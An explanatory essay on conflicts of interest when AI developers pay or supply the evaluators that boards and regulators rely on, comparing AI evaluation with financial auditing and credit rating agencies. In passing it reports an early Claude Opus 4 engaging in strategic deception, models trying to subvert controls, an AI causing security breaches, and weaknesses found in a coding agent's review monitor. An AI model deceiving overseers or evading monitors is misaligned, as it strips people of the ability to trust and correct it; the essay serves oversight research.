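# Conflicts of interest when AI developers pay the evaluators their overseers rely on

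## What the conflict of interest is and how it can bend a finding

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models. Third-party evaluators are outside organizations that test these models or review the developers' safety practices, and report what they find. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research look for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and for tendencies such as deceiving users. Few people outside a developer could repeat this work, so boards, regulators and the public rely partly on the evaluators' reports to judge how safe the models are.

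Evaluators in turn rely on developers for computing power, access to unreleased models, future work and, in some cases, fees. How much they rely on them varies by evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a field funded by a mixture of philanthropy and developers' payments, while METR says it takes no payment from developers for evaluations.

People who worry about evaluators depending on developers for payment have proposed four remedies. The first is to end payment by developers. The second is to have an independent committee of the developer's board choose and pay the evaluator, much as American boards do with financial auditors. The third is to have a public authority choose the evaluator while the developer still pays. The fourth is for evaluators to take no fee and disclose every tie. Which remedy makes sense depends on how the dependence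 puts pressure on evaluators.

### Who wants what

Management, meaning the executives responsible for the developer's products, schedule and revenue, wants to release models on time. It also has honest reasons to want an evaluation. According to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of developers, third-party assessments can confirm safety claims, add independence of method and supplement the developer's own expertise. An executive can want these benefits and still hope for a favourable result before the launch date.

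The safety committee is a group of directors who are independent of management and oversee the safety of the models. They want to hear what management has missed or played down. But they serve the same company, and it loses money when a launch is delayed, even if the committee orders the delay.

The evaluator wants its findings to be right and to be believed, since its value depends mostly on its reputation. It also wants to pay its staff, work on the newest models and be invited back.

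Outside overseers, whether regulators or the public, want an accurate account with enough detail to act on, but they often get a conclusion without the evidence. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult. The assessor reads confidential material and publishes only the conclusions drawn from it. A safety committee can ask for the unredacted report, but a member of the public who reads that the confidential facts look fine has to trust the assessor.

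### A pressure that needs no dishonesty

*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2009 National Academies chapter on doctors and researchers with ties to drug companies, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. For an evaluator, the primary interest is an accurate report, and winning the next contract is a secondary one. The secondary interest is usually legitimate. The conflict exists whether or not it ever changes a finding, so even an evaluator that never lets money influence its work can have one.

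The National Academies considered looking at the evaluator's motives or at the finding itself, but both approaches have problems. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, and trying to would be intrusive. Most people who rely on a finding cannot check it, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. Many professional decisions are also close calls, with respectable reasons on each side. This is true of AI evaluation, where someone has to decide how hard to push a model before concluding that it lacks an ability.

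The chapter also distinguishes conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two legitimate duties collide. An evaluator that withholds the details of a bioweapons test because it is weighing security against openness faces a conflict of obligation, while one that withholds an embarrassing failure rate to keep a client happy has a conflict of interest. Readers of the published report may be unable to tell the two redactions apart.

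### Five powers

"Who pays?" bundles together several powers that different people can hold:

- supplying the money, so that the fee leaves one's own account;
- controlling the budget, which includes its size, its timing and whether it can stop;
- choosing the evaluator, and later renewing or dismissing it;
- setting the scope and the access: which questions, which version of the model, how much time, which tools;
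- deciding what is published, and when.

A funder can supply money without controlling it by giving up the right to take it back. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used this distinction to code evaluation projects. They counted a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will, but counted credits from a provider as only partly under its control. The party that chooses the evaluator also need not be the one that pays. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, the audit firm BABL AI points out that the general standard for assurance work has a separate role for the "engaging party", who commissions the job and may be a regulator, the assessed firm or somebody else.

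Different parties can control an evaluation's scope and access to the models. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by government institutes, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and prepared test data in Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Across twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure were never more than partly independent. The sample is small, and the finding is more about what evaluators were able to do than whether anyone pressured them. It does show that controlling one part of an evaluation may give evaluators little independence if they don't control the others.

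So taking one power over an evaluation away from a developer's management leaves the others in place. If a foundation pays, management can still refuse access to the next model. If a safety committee chooses the evaluator, management's engineers may still decide which version it sees and how quickly they answer its questions. A regulator can appoint the evaluator, but the developer may then redact the report. Brundage and colleagues argue that even when a contract fixes the fee regardless of the result, the evaluator may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favorable findings.

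### How the pressure reaches the report

The simplest way for a developer to get a lenient report is to hire an evaluator who is already lenient. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) observe that companies free to choose their auditor have an incentive to pick the firm most likely to approve their accounts. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) list the same danger for AI and add that the candidate evaluators may come from a narrow group.

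Such a group can also form without anyone picking it. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked 206 American forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. Most (68%) would work for any of the defence, the prosecution and the court. Another 20% refused all such work, and 9% would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution. Those 9% opposed capital punishment more strongly than the psychologists who would work for all three. Something similar could happen in AI if the researchers most suspicious of developers decline to work with them, though Neal's survey is not evidence that it does.

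Once hired, an evaluator risks losing future work if its findings displease the developer. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Auditors may also bid low for a first contract in the hope of profitable work later, and there is some evidence that this makes them more accommodating. Even a big firm that could easily survive losing one client has this problem, because the career of the partner in charge may depend on that account. Moore and colleagues concede, however, that they have only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse. The evidence about AI evaluators is weaker still. Brundage and colleagues say that evaluators "may face implicit pressure" to avoid findings that could lose them access, but they infer this from the incentives rather than from a count of reports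 that changed.

Pressure can also affect the choice of research question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* collects several examples from medical research. In one set of projects sponsored by the food industry, 40% looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% at highly processed food. An overview of clinical trials from 2006 found that most of the industry-funded ones compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug, so they couldn't show whether a rival's product was better. Such studies can be accurate but unhelpful. An AI evaluator could produce the same kind of report by testing a model only in conversation when the developer is about to sell it as an agent that acts on its own.

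A conflict of interest can also affect how a report words its conclusions. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, a 2016 study of reviews about artificially sweetened drinks and weight, found five reviews that drew favourable conclusions from unfavourable results. All five had authors with financial conflicts of interest, but none had industry sponsorship, so knowing who funded a project isn't enough to rule out a conflict. Five is a tiny number, but the same pattern would be worrying in a safety report, where a calm summary could accompany alarming tables.

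Who hires an expert can affect which evidence the expert stresses, even when the overall conclusion stays the same. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students the same summary of a child abuse case and randomly told each that the defence, the victim's side or the court had retained them. The groups' overall ratings of the statement's credibility did not differ significantly, but participants working for the defence stressed the evidence against the statement more than those working for the victim's side did. Half the participants used a structured method for comparing hypotheses, but it made no significant difference.

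All of this can happen to people who believe they are being fair, and Moore and colleagues think that this is the usual case. They call the process "moral seduction". People accept welcome evidence easily and look for faults in unwelcome evidence. They are more willing to approve someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves, which matters if an evaluator's job is to review the developer's own risk report. They also compromise themselves gradually. For example, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year, lets a slightly worse one pass the next year to avoid disowning the first decision, and by the fourth year is helping to hide the whole history.

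Experiments support the psychological part of this account. In a study by Murrie and colleagues, which Neal summarises, forensic experts scored an offender's risk from a file they took to be a real case. The researchers varied only which side the experts believed had hired them, and those who thought they worked for the prosecution gave higher scores, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations on one measure. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that people's private judgments leaned the same way as their public ones even when they had clear incentives to be objective, so they apparently believed what they said. The size of these effects may not carry over to AI evaluation, which lacks the two declared opponents of a courtroom.

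Not everyone thought this justified changing the auditing system. The accounting scholar Nelson argued for trusting the profession and gathering more data first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk. The disagreement matters for the choice of remedy. The threat of a fine may deter an evaluator who knows that a report is false, but it gives an evaluator who sincerely believes the report no reason to reconsider it.

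### What a renewal is worth

A made-up example shows how an evaluator's fear of losing a client might weigh against its fear of being caught. Suppose the evaluator earns $1 million a year from one developer, which renews the contract each year with probability r. The expected future fees, in millions of dollars, are r + r² + r³ + …, or r/(1 − r). That is $9 million if the chance of renewal is 90%, and $1 million if it is 50%.

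If the evaluator reports a bad finding, the chance that management is willing to renew drops permanently from 90% to 50%, and the evaluator can expect to lose $8 million. If it files a false report instead, it has a 20% chance of being exposed and losing $20 million, which is an expected loss of $4 million. On these numbers, an honest report costs the evaluator an average of $4 million more than a false one.

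Suppose instead that a safety committee decides whether to renew the contract, and that bad news lowers the odds of renewal only to 85%. The expected loss falls to about $3.3 million, which is less than the penalty, so the evaluator is better off reporting honestly.

| Chance of renewal after bad news | Expected further fees | Cost of reporting honestly | Cheaper course, given a $4 million expected penalty |
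|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | $5.7 million | $3.3 million | Honest report |
| 83.3% | $5 million | $4 million | Neither |
| 80% | $4 million | $5 million | False report |
| 50% | $1 million | $8 million | False report |

The developer's money pays the fee in every row. The rows differ only in how the person with the power to renew reacts to bad news, and the committee can let the odds slip by less than seven percentage points before the false report becomes cheaper again. Moore and colleagues proposed a rule for auditors that would remove this reaction from the calculation. A client would hire a firm for a fixed term of perhaps five years, could not dismiss it during that term, and would then have to switch firms. The auditor would therefore lose no fees from that client by honestly reporting bad news.

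The result depends on several assumptions. One is that a bad report permanently lowers the evaluator's odds of renewal. If it lowers them only for the next renewal and they then return to 90%, the cost under management is $4 million and the evaluator has no financial reason to prefer either course. The result also depends on the chance of exposure. At 10%, the expected penalty is only $2 million, and even the committee's 85% renewal odds are too low to make honesty the more profitable course. Above 40%, honesty is more profitable even with management in charge. Discounting at 10% a year reduces the $8 million loss to about $3.7 million, but it also reduces a penalty that arrives three years later to about $3 million.

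The sum also counts the whole fee as profit. An evaluator that spends $800,000 to earn its $1 million has only a fifth as much to lose, provided it can cut those costs when the client leaves. But other developers may hear about the bad report and stay away, which would increase the loss. The example also assumes that the evaluator decides by comparing average outcomes. Moore and colleagues note that people who face a certain loss tend to gamble on a larger but uncertain one, which would favour the false report even in some cases where the averages favour honesty.

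The 85% is the assumption that matters most. If a committee asks management whether to rehire the evaluator and does what management says, the figure could fall back to 50%, even though the committee is still the party named on the contract.

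## Who pays AI evaluators today, and in what form

The evaluator in that example depended on a yearly fee from one developer. Real evaluators have more complicated finances. Some refuse fees but accept free computing power from the developer. Others sell software, have a developer among their investors, or do unrelated business with the company they assess.

Developers still run most evaluations themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, draws on 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests. It traces each evaluation cited in the cards to whoever ran it, and then to that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it maps, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 for everyone else, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators test models from several developers, and some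 receive money from developers they help to evaluate. This count gives a quick benchmark the same weight as a month of expert testing, so it is a poor guide to how much of the total effort comes from outside.

The researchers also tested whether evaluators' funding comes from unusually few sources. In a small field with few funders, some will recur by chance, so the researchers compared the actual concentration with what random allocation would produce. The actual concentration was significantly higher, with a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources appearing repeatedly. Two evaluators that seem to confirm each other's work may therefore share a funder, and both could lose funding if that funder changed its priorities. We can't tell from this test whether any funder has influenced a finding.

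The field is small. Brundage and colleagues name four specialized private evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular), along with government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

Whether a developer pays an outside evaluator depends partly on the evaluator's own rules. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers compensation to all its third-party assessors and that some decline it. OpenAI pays in money or in credits towards the cost of using its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. This doesn't rule out considering an evaluator's past results when deciding whom to hire next.

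### Evaluators that refuse fees

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It runs mostly on donations. The supporters it names include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED; foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences; and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The AI Security Institute, which is also an evaluator, gives it money too. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

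Besides refusing developers' payment for evaluations, METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct, though in an earlier fundraising post it was open to gifts from individual employees who weren't senior decision-makers, provided such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

METR does accept free model access and a significant supply of free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for model use. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have provided them. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In the same fundraising post, it noted that several developers let it use their models for free even when it was not running an evaluation, and gave this as an example of a conflicting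 incentive. If a developer stopped the supply after a harsh report, METR would have to buy the tokens or cut back on research that may have nothing to do with that developer.

Part of the difficulty is that OpenAI and METR use the word "compensation" differently. OpenAI counts subsidized model use as compensation, whereas METR lists tokens separately and says that it takes no compensation. METR is open about the tokens, but someone who reads only that it is unpaid could conclude that developers give it nothing of financial value.

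Refusing fees also makes it harder for METR to hire. It competes with developers for researchers, and has acknowledged that its fundraising limits its recruiting to some degree, especially as AI companies raise their pay. Larger donations could ease that problem, but they wouldn't replace the access that some assessments require. METR has assessed DeepSeek and Qwen models without any company's involvement. However, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) required each participating developer's most capable internal model and a wide range of non-public information, which only the developers could supply.

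Similarly, neither Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI for the lab's first embedded assessment. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, with access to internal systems. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its team will spend six weeks reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices, on-site infrastructure and temporary workspace.

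These contributions seem less worrying than a general supply of free tokens. Transluce can't keep the desks, and it could hardly test an internal-only model outside OpenAI's systems. If the pilot ended early, Transluce would lose the project but not a subsidy for its other research.

The prospect of further work may matter more. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment after the pilot, in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not finalized the details. The six weeks begin in early December, so Transluce may be negotiating the next project while it writes its report on this one. It also hopes to place evaluators inside other developers. The promise to take no payment covers only the pilot, so it is unclear how Transluce would fund that larger programme.

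### Evaluators with something else to sell

Apollo Research has moved from relying on philanthropy towards operating as a business. It specializes in studying scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. For its first few years it worked under a fiscal sponsor, an organization that receives and manages money on a project's behalf. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a $2,178,700 grant that followed support in June 2023.

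In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, citing fast-growing market demand for its research and evaluations. It also set up a separate team to build safety products and said new governance mechanisms would keep it committed to its mission.

Developers are presumably part of that market, but Apollo does not appear to have published what any of them pays. OpenAI's policy is to offer every assessor compensation, so Apollo has probably received money or credits for some of its work, though it may have declined them. There also appears to be no public breakdown of Apollo's income between developers, grants and product sales, so it is impossible to say how much losing a developer as a client would hurt Apollo financially.

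Repeat work is easier to see. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 system cards to which Apollo contributed between August 2024 and July 2026. Twelve are OpenAI's, three are Anthropic's and one is Meta's. If OpenAI pays for these assessments, or if Apollo's reputation depends on early access to important models, OpenAI matters far more to Apollo than any other developer.

The same list contains some evidence that unfavorable findings don't always end the relationship. In May 2025 Apollo reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Anthropic still had Apollo assess Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and no Anthropic model appears on the list after that. The list doesn't explain why, and it leaves out evaluations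 that developers never requested, so neither event supports a firm conclusion.

For its newest project with OpenAI, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI is supplying the tools and computing power, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Whether OpenAI also pays Apollo a fee does not appear to be public.

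Apollo also sells Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents and blocks dangerous actions. It has free and enterprise versions, and Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* advertises that it works immediately with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Watcher's customers are the companies that use these agents, so sales could make Apollo less dependent on developers' fees. But Watcher has to keep working with the developers' software, which gives Apollo another reason to stay on good terms with them.

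Watcher could also give Apollo a reason to be too harsh, since alarming findings about coding agents are good advertising for a monitor. In September 2026 Apollo looked for weaknesses in Codex auto-review, part of OpenAI's system for checking its agent. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes this work on the same page as Watcher, and adds that Apollo is helping OpenAI fix the vulnerabilities it found. Apollo was therefore testing a system that may do some of the same work as its own product. There is no evidence that this affected the results, but an evaluator's own products are worth asking about as well as the developer's fee.

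### A rival's investment and a possible buyer

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Anthropic invested in the company's Series A funding round in April 2025 (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire, Apollo, METR and Transluce as its four embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, it part-owns a company that is assessing one of Anthropic's main rivals. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic has sold the stake, or whether the investment gave it any control.

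The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, called AEF-1. They cover this situation only in part. Bak-Coleman reads them as requiring Goodfire to disclose a stake that a competitor of the assessed developer still held. But the rule against financial control applies only to the developer being assessed, so control by a competitor would not break it.

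OpenAI has also considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

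A sale at that price would bring Goodfire's owners more than 500 times the $9 million in expected fees from the made-up example. The refusal suggests that Goodfire isn't desperate to please OpenAI, but talks could resume. Goodfire might be tempted to judge OpenAI harshly because Anthropic is an investor, or leniently because it hopes for a better offer, and there is no reason to expect these pressures to cancel out.

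OpenAI said Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make models safer. To Mowshowitz, this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Neither company appears to have disclosed any fee. Researchers who hire someone to debug a training run generally want to hear about the bugs, so Goodfire may feel little pressure to flatter OpenAI. But a board or regulator could mistake this help for an independent judgment of whether OpenAI's models are safe.

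### Anthropic's payments to Accenture

The clearest case of a developer paying its evaluator is Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead a team to test models and their safeguards and to assess alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's.

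Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, about 90 times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant to Apollo. Anthropic may spend some of its $1 billion on its own staff and systems, so not all of it will necessarily go to Accenture. Still, developers can put much more money into evaluation than the field has been used to.

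Anthropic itself doesn't think paying its evaluator directly is the best way to fund evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would prefer the money to come from a common pool or from government, and is paying directly because neither source exists yet. This is a reasonable explanation for starting with direct payment, but it gives no assurance that the payments will stop influencing the evaluator in the meantime, or that Anthropic and Accenture will want to change a profitable arrangement later.

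Accenture is also a major customer of Anthropic, the company it will assess. According to Stanciuc, it is already Anthropic's largest deployment of Claude Code. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic presents this experience as an advantage because Accenture knows how companies use AI in practice. A big customer also has good reason to want to know about a product's faults. But a report that Claude was unsafe could embarrass Accenture in front of its clients and call its own use of the product into question.

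That interest would remain even if a safety committee chose Accenture and approved its fee, or if the fee came from a central pool that developers fund but someone else controls. Either arrangement would need a separate rule about what other business the evaluator can do with the developer. Accenture's size does not guarantee independence either, because the people at Faculty who run the contract may depend on it as an audit partner depends on one big account.

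Direct payment by developers may soon become more common. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that an Illinois bill, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with its rules. The developer therefore hires the auditor and presumably pays it. Philanthropy could cover the cost instead, but donors may not want to pay for an audit that the law requires of a wealthy company.

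### What public disclosures leave out

Contracts can keep evaluators' fees secret. In the extracts OpenAI published in 2025 from its agreements with outside assessors, confidential information includes the terms of the agreement itself, so an assessor bound by that clause would need permission to reveal its fee. OpenAI does allow some disclosure, since Transluce has published its terms in detail. Evaluators that take no money have good reason to say so, but silence about payment is hard to interpret because a contract may prevent even a highly paid evaluator from disclosing its fee.

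Even an evaluator that discloses a fee may not reveal how much it depends on that money. A $1 million contract is half the income of an evaluator with $2 million a year and 1% of the income of one with $100 million. Free tokens are even harder to assess, because their list price may be far above what they cost the developer to provide, and an unreleased model has no list price.

Some of the strongest incentives come from things that haven't happened yet, such as a job offer, a second contract or the sale of a company. AEF-1 asks whether the staff working on an evaluation are also employed by the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objects that an evaluator discussing a job with the developer could truthfully answer no. Reporters revealed OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire, which a list of current payments would not have included.

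In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that some of the billionaires whose charities support evaluators also invest in AI companies, so their donations may be less independent of the industry than they look.

The ICML study has the same limits, as *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* acknowledges, because it can map only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose. It also starts from evaluations that developers chose to cite, so it would miss an evaluator if a developer dropped it before publication and left its work out of the system card. Missing ties could make the funding look more or less concentrated than it is.

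The table sets out each evaluator's known ties as of early December 2026. "Unclear" means that the public information does not settle the question.

| Evaluator | Fee from developer | Product sales or other business | Equity | Donated compute | Access that developers control | Philanthropic donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None for risk assessments | Small advisory contract with the European AI Office | None; nonprofit | Free tokens from several developers | Internal models and non-public information | Foundations, pooled funds and individuals |
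| Transluce | None for the OpenAI pilot | Makes Docent, a tool for analysing agents; income from it unclear | None; nonprofit | OpenAI covers compute for the pilot | Selected models, tests and records at OpenAI | Unclear |
| Apollo Research | Unclear; some payment likely | Sells Watcher | For-profit company; shareholdings unclear | OpenAI supplies compute for the pilot | Early models, training data and staff | Open Philanthropy, before Apollo became a company |
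| Goodfire | Unclear | Has its own interpretability platform | Anthropic invested in 2025; OpenAI explored a purchase | Unclear | Model internals at OpenAI | None known |
| Accenture | Yes, from Anthropic | Uses Claude Code and helps clients deploy AI | None known | Unclear | Comparable to an Anthropic employee's | None known |

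## The view that payment by the assessed firm is the problem: credit rating agencies

Anthropic would rather not pay Accenture directly. The first of the four remedies would bar all developers from paying for their own assessments, and its strictest version would also bar them from giving evaluators free computing power.

People can argue for this ban without accusing any evaluator of dishonesty. Suppose ten honest evaluators differ slightly in how strict they are. If developers stop hiring the strictest one each year, the field becomes more lenient even if no evaluator changes their standards. The remaining evaluators can also see that developers stopped hiring the strictest ones.

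Milder remedies don't stop this. Readers learn from disclosure that an evaluator has a reason to be lenient, but not how lenient it has been. If a committee of the developer's board hires the evaluator, the developer is still paying. A ban on such payments is also fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector can check the accounts for them, whereas hardly anyone can prove that a payment influenced a finding.

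Credit rating agencies offer a good test of the argument because the largest ones switched from charging investors to charging the companies whose bonds they rate. Researchers can compare ratings from before and after the switch, and can eventually judge how good the ratings were by which borrowers defaulted.

### How issuers came to pay

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. A rating agency judges how likely the borrower, called the issuer, is to repay, and gives the bond a grade from AAA for the safest down to D for default. Grades of BBB and above count as investment grade.

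John Moody published the first ratings, of American railway bonds, in 1909. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, investors began to demand a higher return for holding it. No regulation depended on these grades, so investors were apparently responding to Moody's judgment itself.

For the next sixty years agencies earned their money mainly from investors. Moody's began to charge issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. One likely reason is free-riding, since one investor could buy the ratings and share them with others who paid nothing. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the economist Lawrence White's observation that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. An issuer has more reason to pay, because a good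 rating lowers the interest it pays on its bonds.

Free-riding is still the main obstacle to going back to payment by investors. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that payment by investors is efficient if the agency can overcome free-riding, but otherwise produces too little information. Free-riding is even worse in AI evaluation, because everyone whom a model might harm benefits from a good report on it, but few of them would buy a subscription. A ban on developer payment would therefore require funding from donors, governments or a central pool.

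Regulation made ratings more valuable to issuers. White (2010), in *Markets*, argues that financial regulators put Moody's, S&P and Fitch at the centre of the American bond market by requiring institutions to use their judgments. Many pension funds could buy only investment-grade bonds, for example, so a slightly better grade could bring an issuer many more buyers. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, created an official category of recognized agencies. According to a history from the Mercatus Center, the SEC published no criteria for joining, which made it harder for new agencies to compete.

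### Shopping and catering

An issuer that pays for its rating can get an inflated one in two ways. It can shop, by collecting several opinions and publishing the one it likes best, or an agency can cater to it, by raising the grade to win its business.

Ratings shopping, in which an issuer consults several agencies and publishes only a favourable opinion, works even if every agency is honest. If each agency judges bad bonds correctly 80% of the time, it will call a bad bond good 20% of the time. If the agencies also make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one calls the bond good is 1 − 0.8², or 36%, with two agencies and 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, with three.

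| How often each agency is right | Chance of a good grade for a bad bond: one agency | Best of two | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 80% | 20% | 36% | 49% |
| 60% | 40% | 64% | 78% |

Complex products belong lower in the table because they are harder to judge. Honest agencies disagree about them more often, so the issuer has more to gain from asking another agency. The economists Skreta and Veldkamp made this argument in 2009 with a model in which growing complexity led to more ratings shopping and more biased published ratings.

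*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models shopping and catering together. It divides investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the conflict of interest, and trusting ones, who take a published rating at face value. Trusting investors needn't be foolish, since a pension fund manager whose pay barely depends on the fund's returns has little reason to spend weeks checking a complicated bond. If every investor were sophisticated, a missing rating would look suspicious and issuers would have no reason to shop.

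In their model, the agency posts a fee, studies the bond and proposes a grade. The issuer then decides whether to pay for publication. The agency may earn nothing from a bad grade, so it weighs the fee for a good one against the damage to its reputation if the bond defaults.

Suppose the fee is $500,000 and a default would cost the agency $4 million in future business. If a bad bond has a 20% chance of defaulting, inflating its grade costs the agency $800,000 on average, which is more than the fee, so the agency does better by being honest. If an economic boom reduces that chance to 10%, the expected cost falls to $400,000 and inflating the grade becomes profitable. Booms also bring in more trusting investors, which makes a good grade worth more. Bolton and colleagues found that agencies are also more tempted to inflate grades for large or repeat clients.

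More surprisingly, they found that two honest agencies can produce a worse overall outcome than one, because the second gives the issuer another chance to shop for a better rating. Catering does more damage than shopping, however, and two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates its grades.

Under their remedy, issuers would still pay, but they would do so before the agency started work, so the agency would have no reason to inflate the rating. The agency would also have to publish every rating, which would keep issuers from shopping for the best one. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three main agencies to accept upfront fees, though reportedly only for three years and for complex products. The agreement didn't stop issuers from shopping for ratings.

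Supporters of a ban could reply that an agency that has already been paid this year still wants next year's fee. Bolton and colleagues also consider making every issuer buy a rating from both agencies, so that neither could win extra business by being lenient. But an agency with a guaranteed fee might do careless work, so they want a regulator to oversee its methods.

### What changed when S&P began charging issuers

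For four years, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's at first. After S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average and no longer differed from Moody's. The rise reduced an issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

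An improving economy can't easily explain this, because Moody's was rating the same bonds. Better information might explain it. Becker and Milbourn note that agencies consider a company's private information only if it pays them, so S&P may have learned reassuring facts from its new clients. But S&P raised its grades only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. That looks more like pressure, although private information may also have mattered most for some of those bonds. The rise also doesn't prove that S&P's earlier, lower grades were accurate.

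Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better grades than otherwise similar companies, but didn't default less often. Investors paid less for these companies' bonds than the grades would suggest, so at least some of them had apparently noticed that the grades were too high.

### Ratings in the mortgage boom

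The best-known failures involved structured products. To make one, a bank pools mortgages or other debts and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Investors in the senior tranche have first claim on the money, so agencies can give that tranche their top rating, AAA, even when many of the underlying loans are risky. In 2007 and 2008 agencies downgraded thousands of these products, some by as many as ten steps.

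*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) compared one major agency's ratings of 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), a type of structured product, with the results of the agency's own model. The CDOs were issued between 1997 and 2007. In 84% of cases, the agency gave AAA to a larger share of the CDO than its model supported. The average excess was 12.1% of the CDO.

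The agency raised the AAA share most for the CDOs that did worst in its model. In the bottom fifth, an average of 42.6% of each CDO qualified for AAA under the model, but the agency allowed 69.4%. In the top fifth, 85.3% qualified and the agency added almost nothing. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its model and its own default standards, the tranches it rated AAA would have been rated BBB on average.

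Neither the experience of a CDO's managers nor protections such as insurance explained these adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments later had more downgrades. Overruling a model can be good judgment when an analyst may know something it leaves out, but here the agency was too generous. This doesn't show that fees were the reason.

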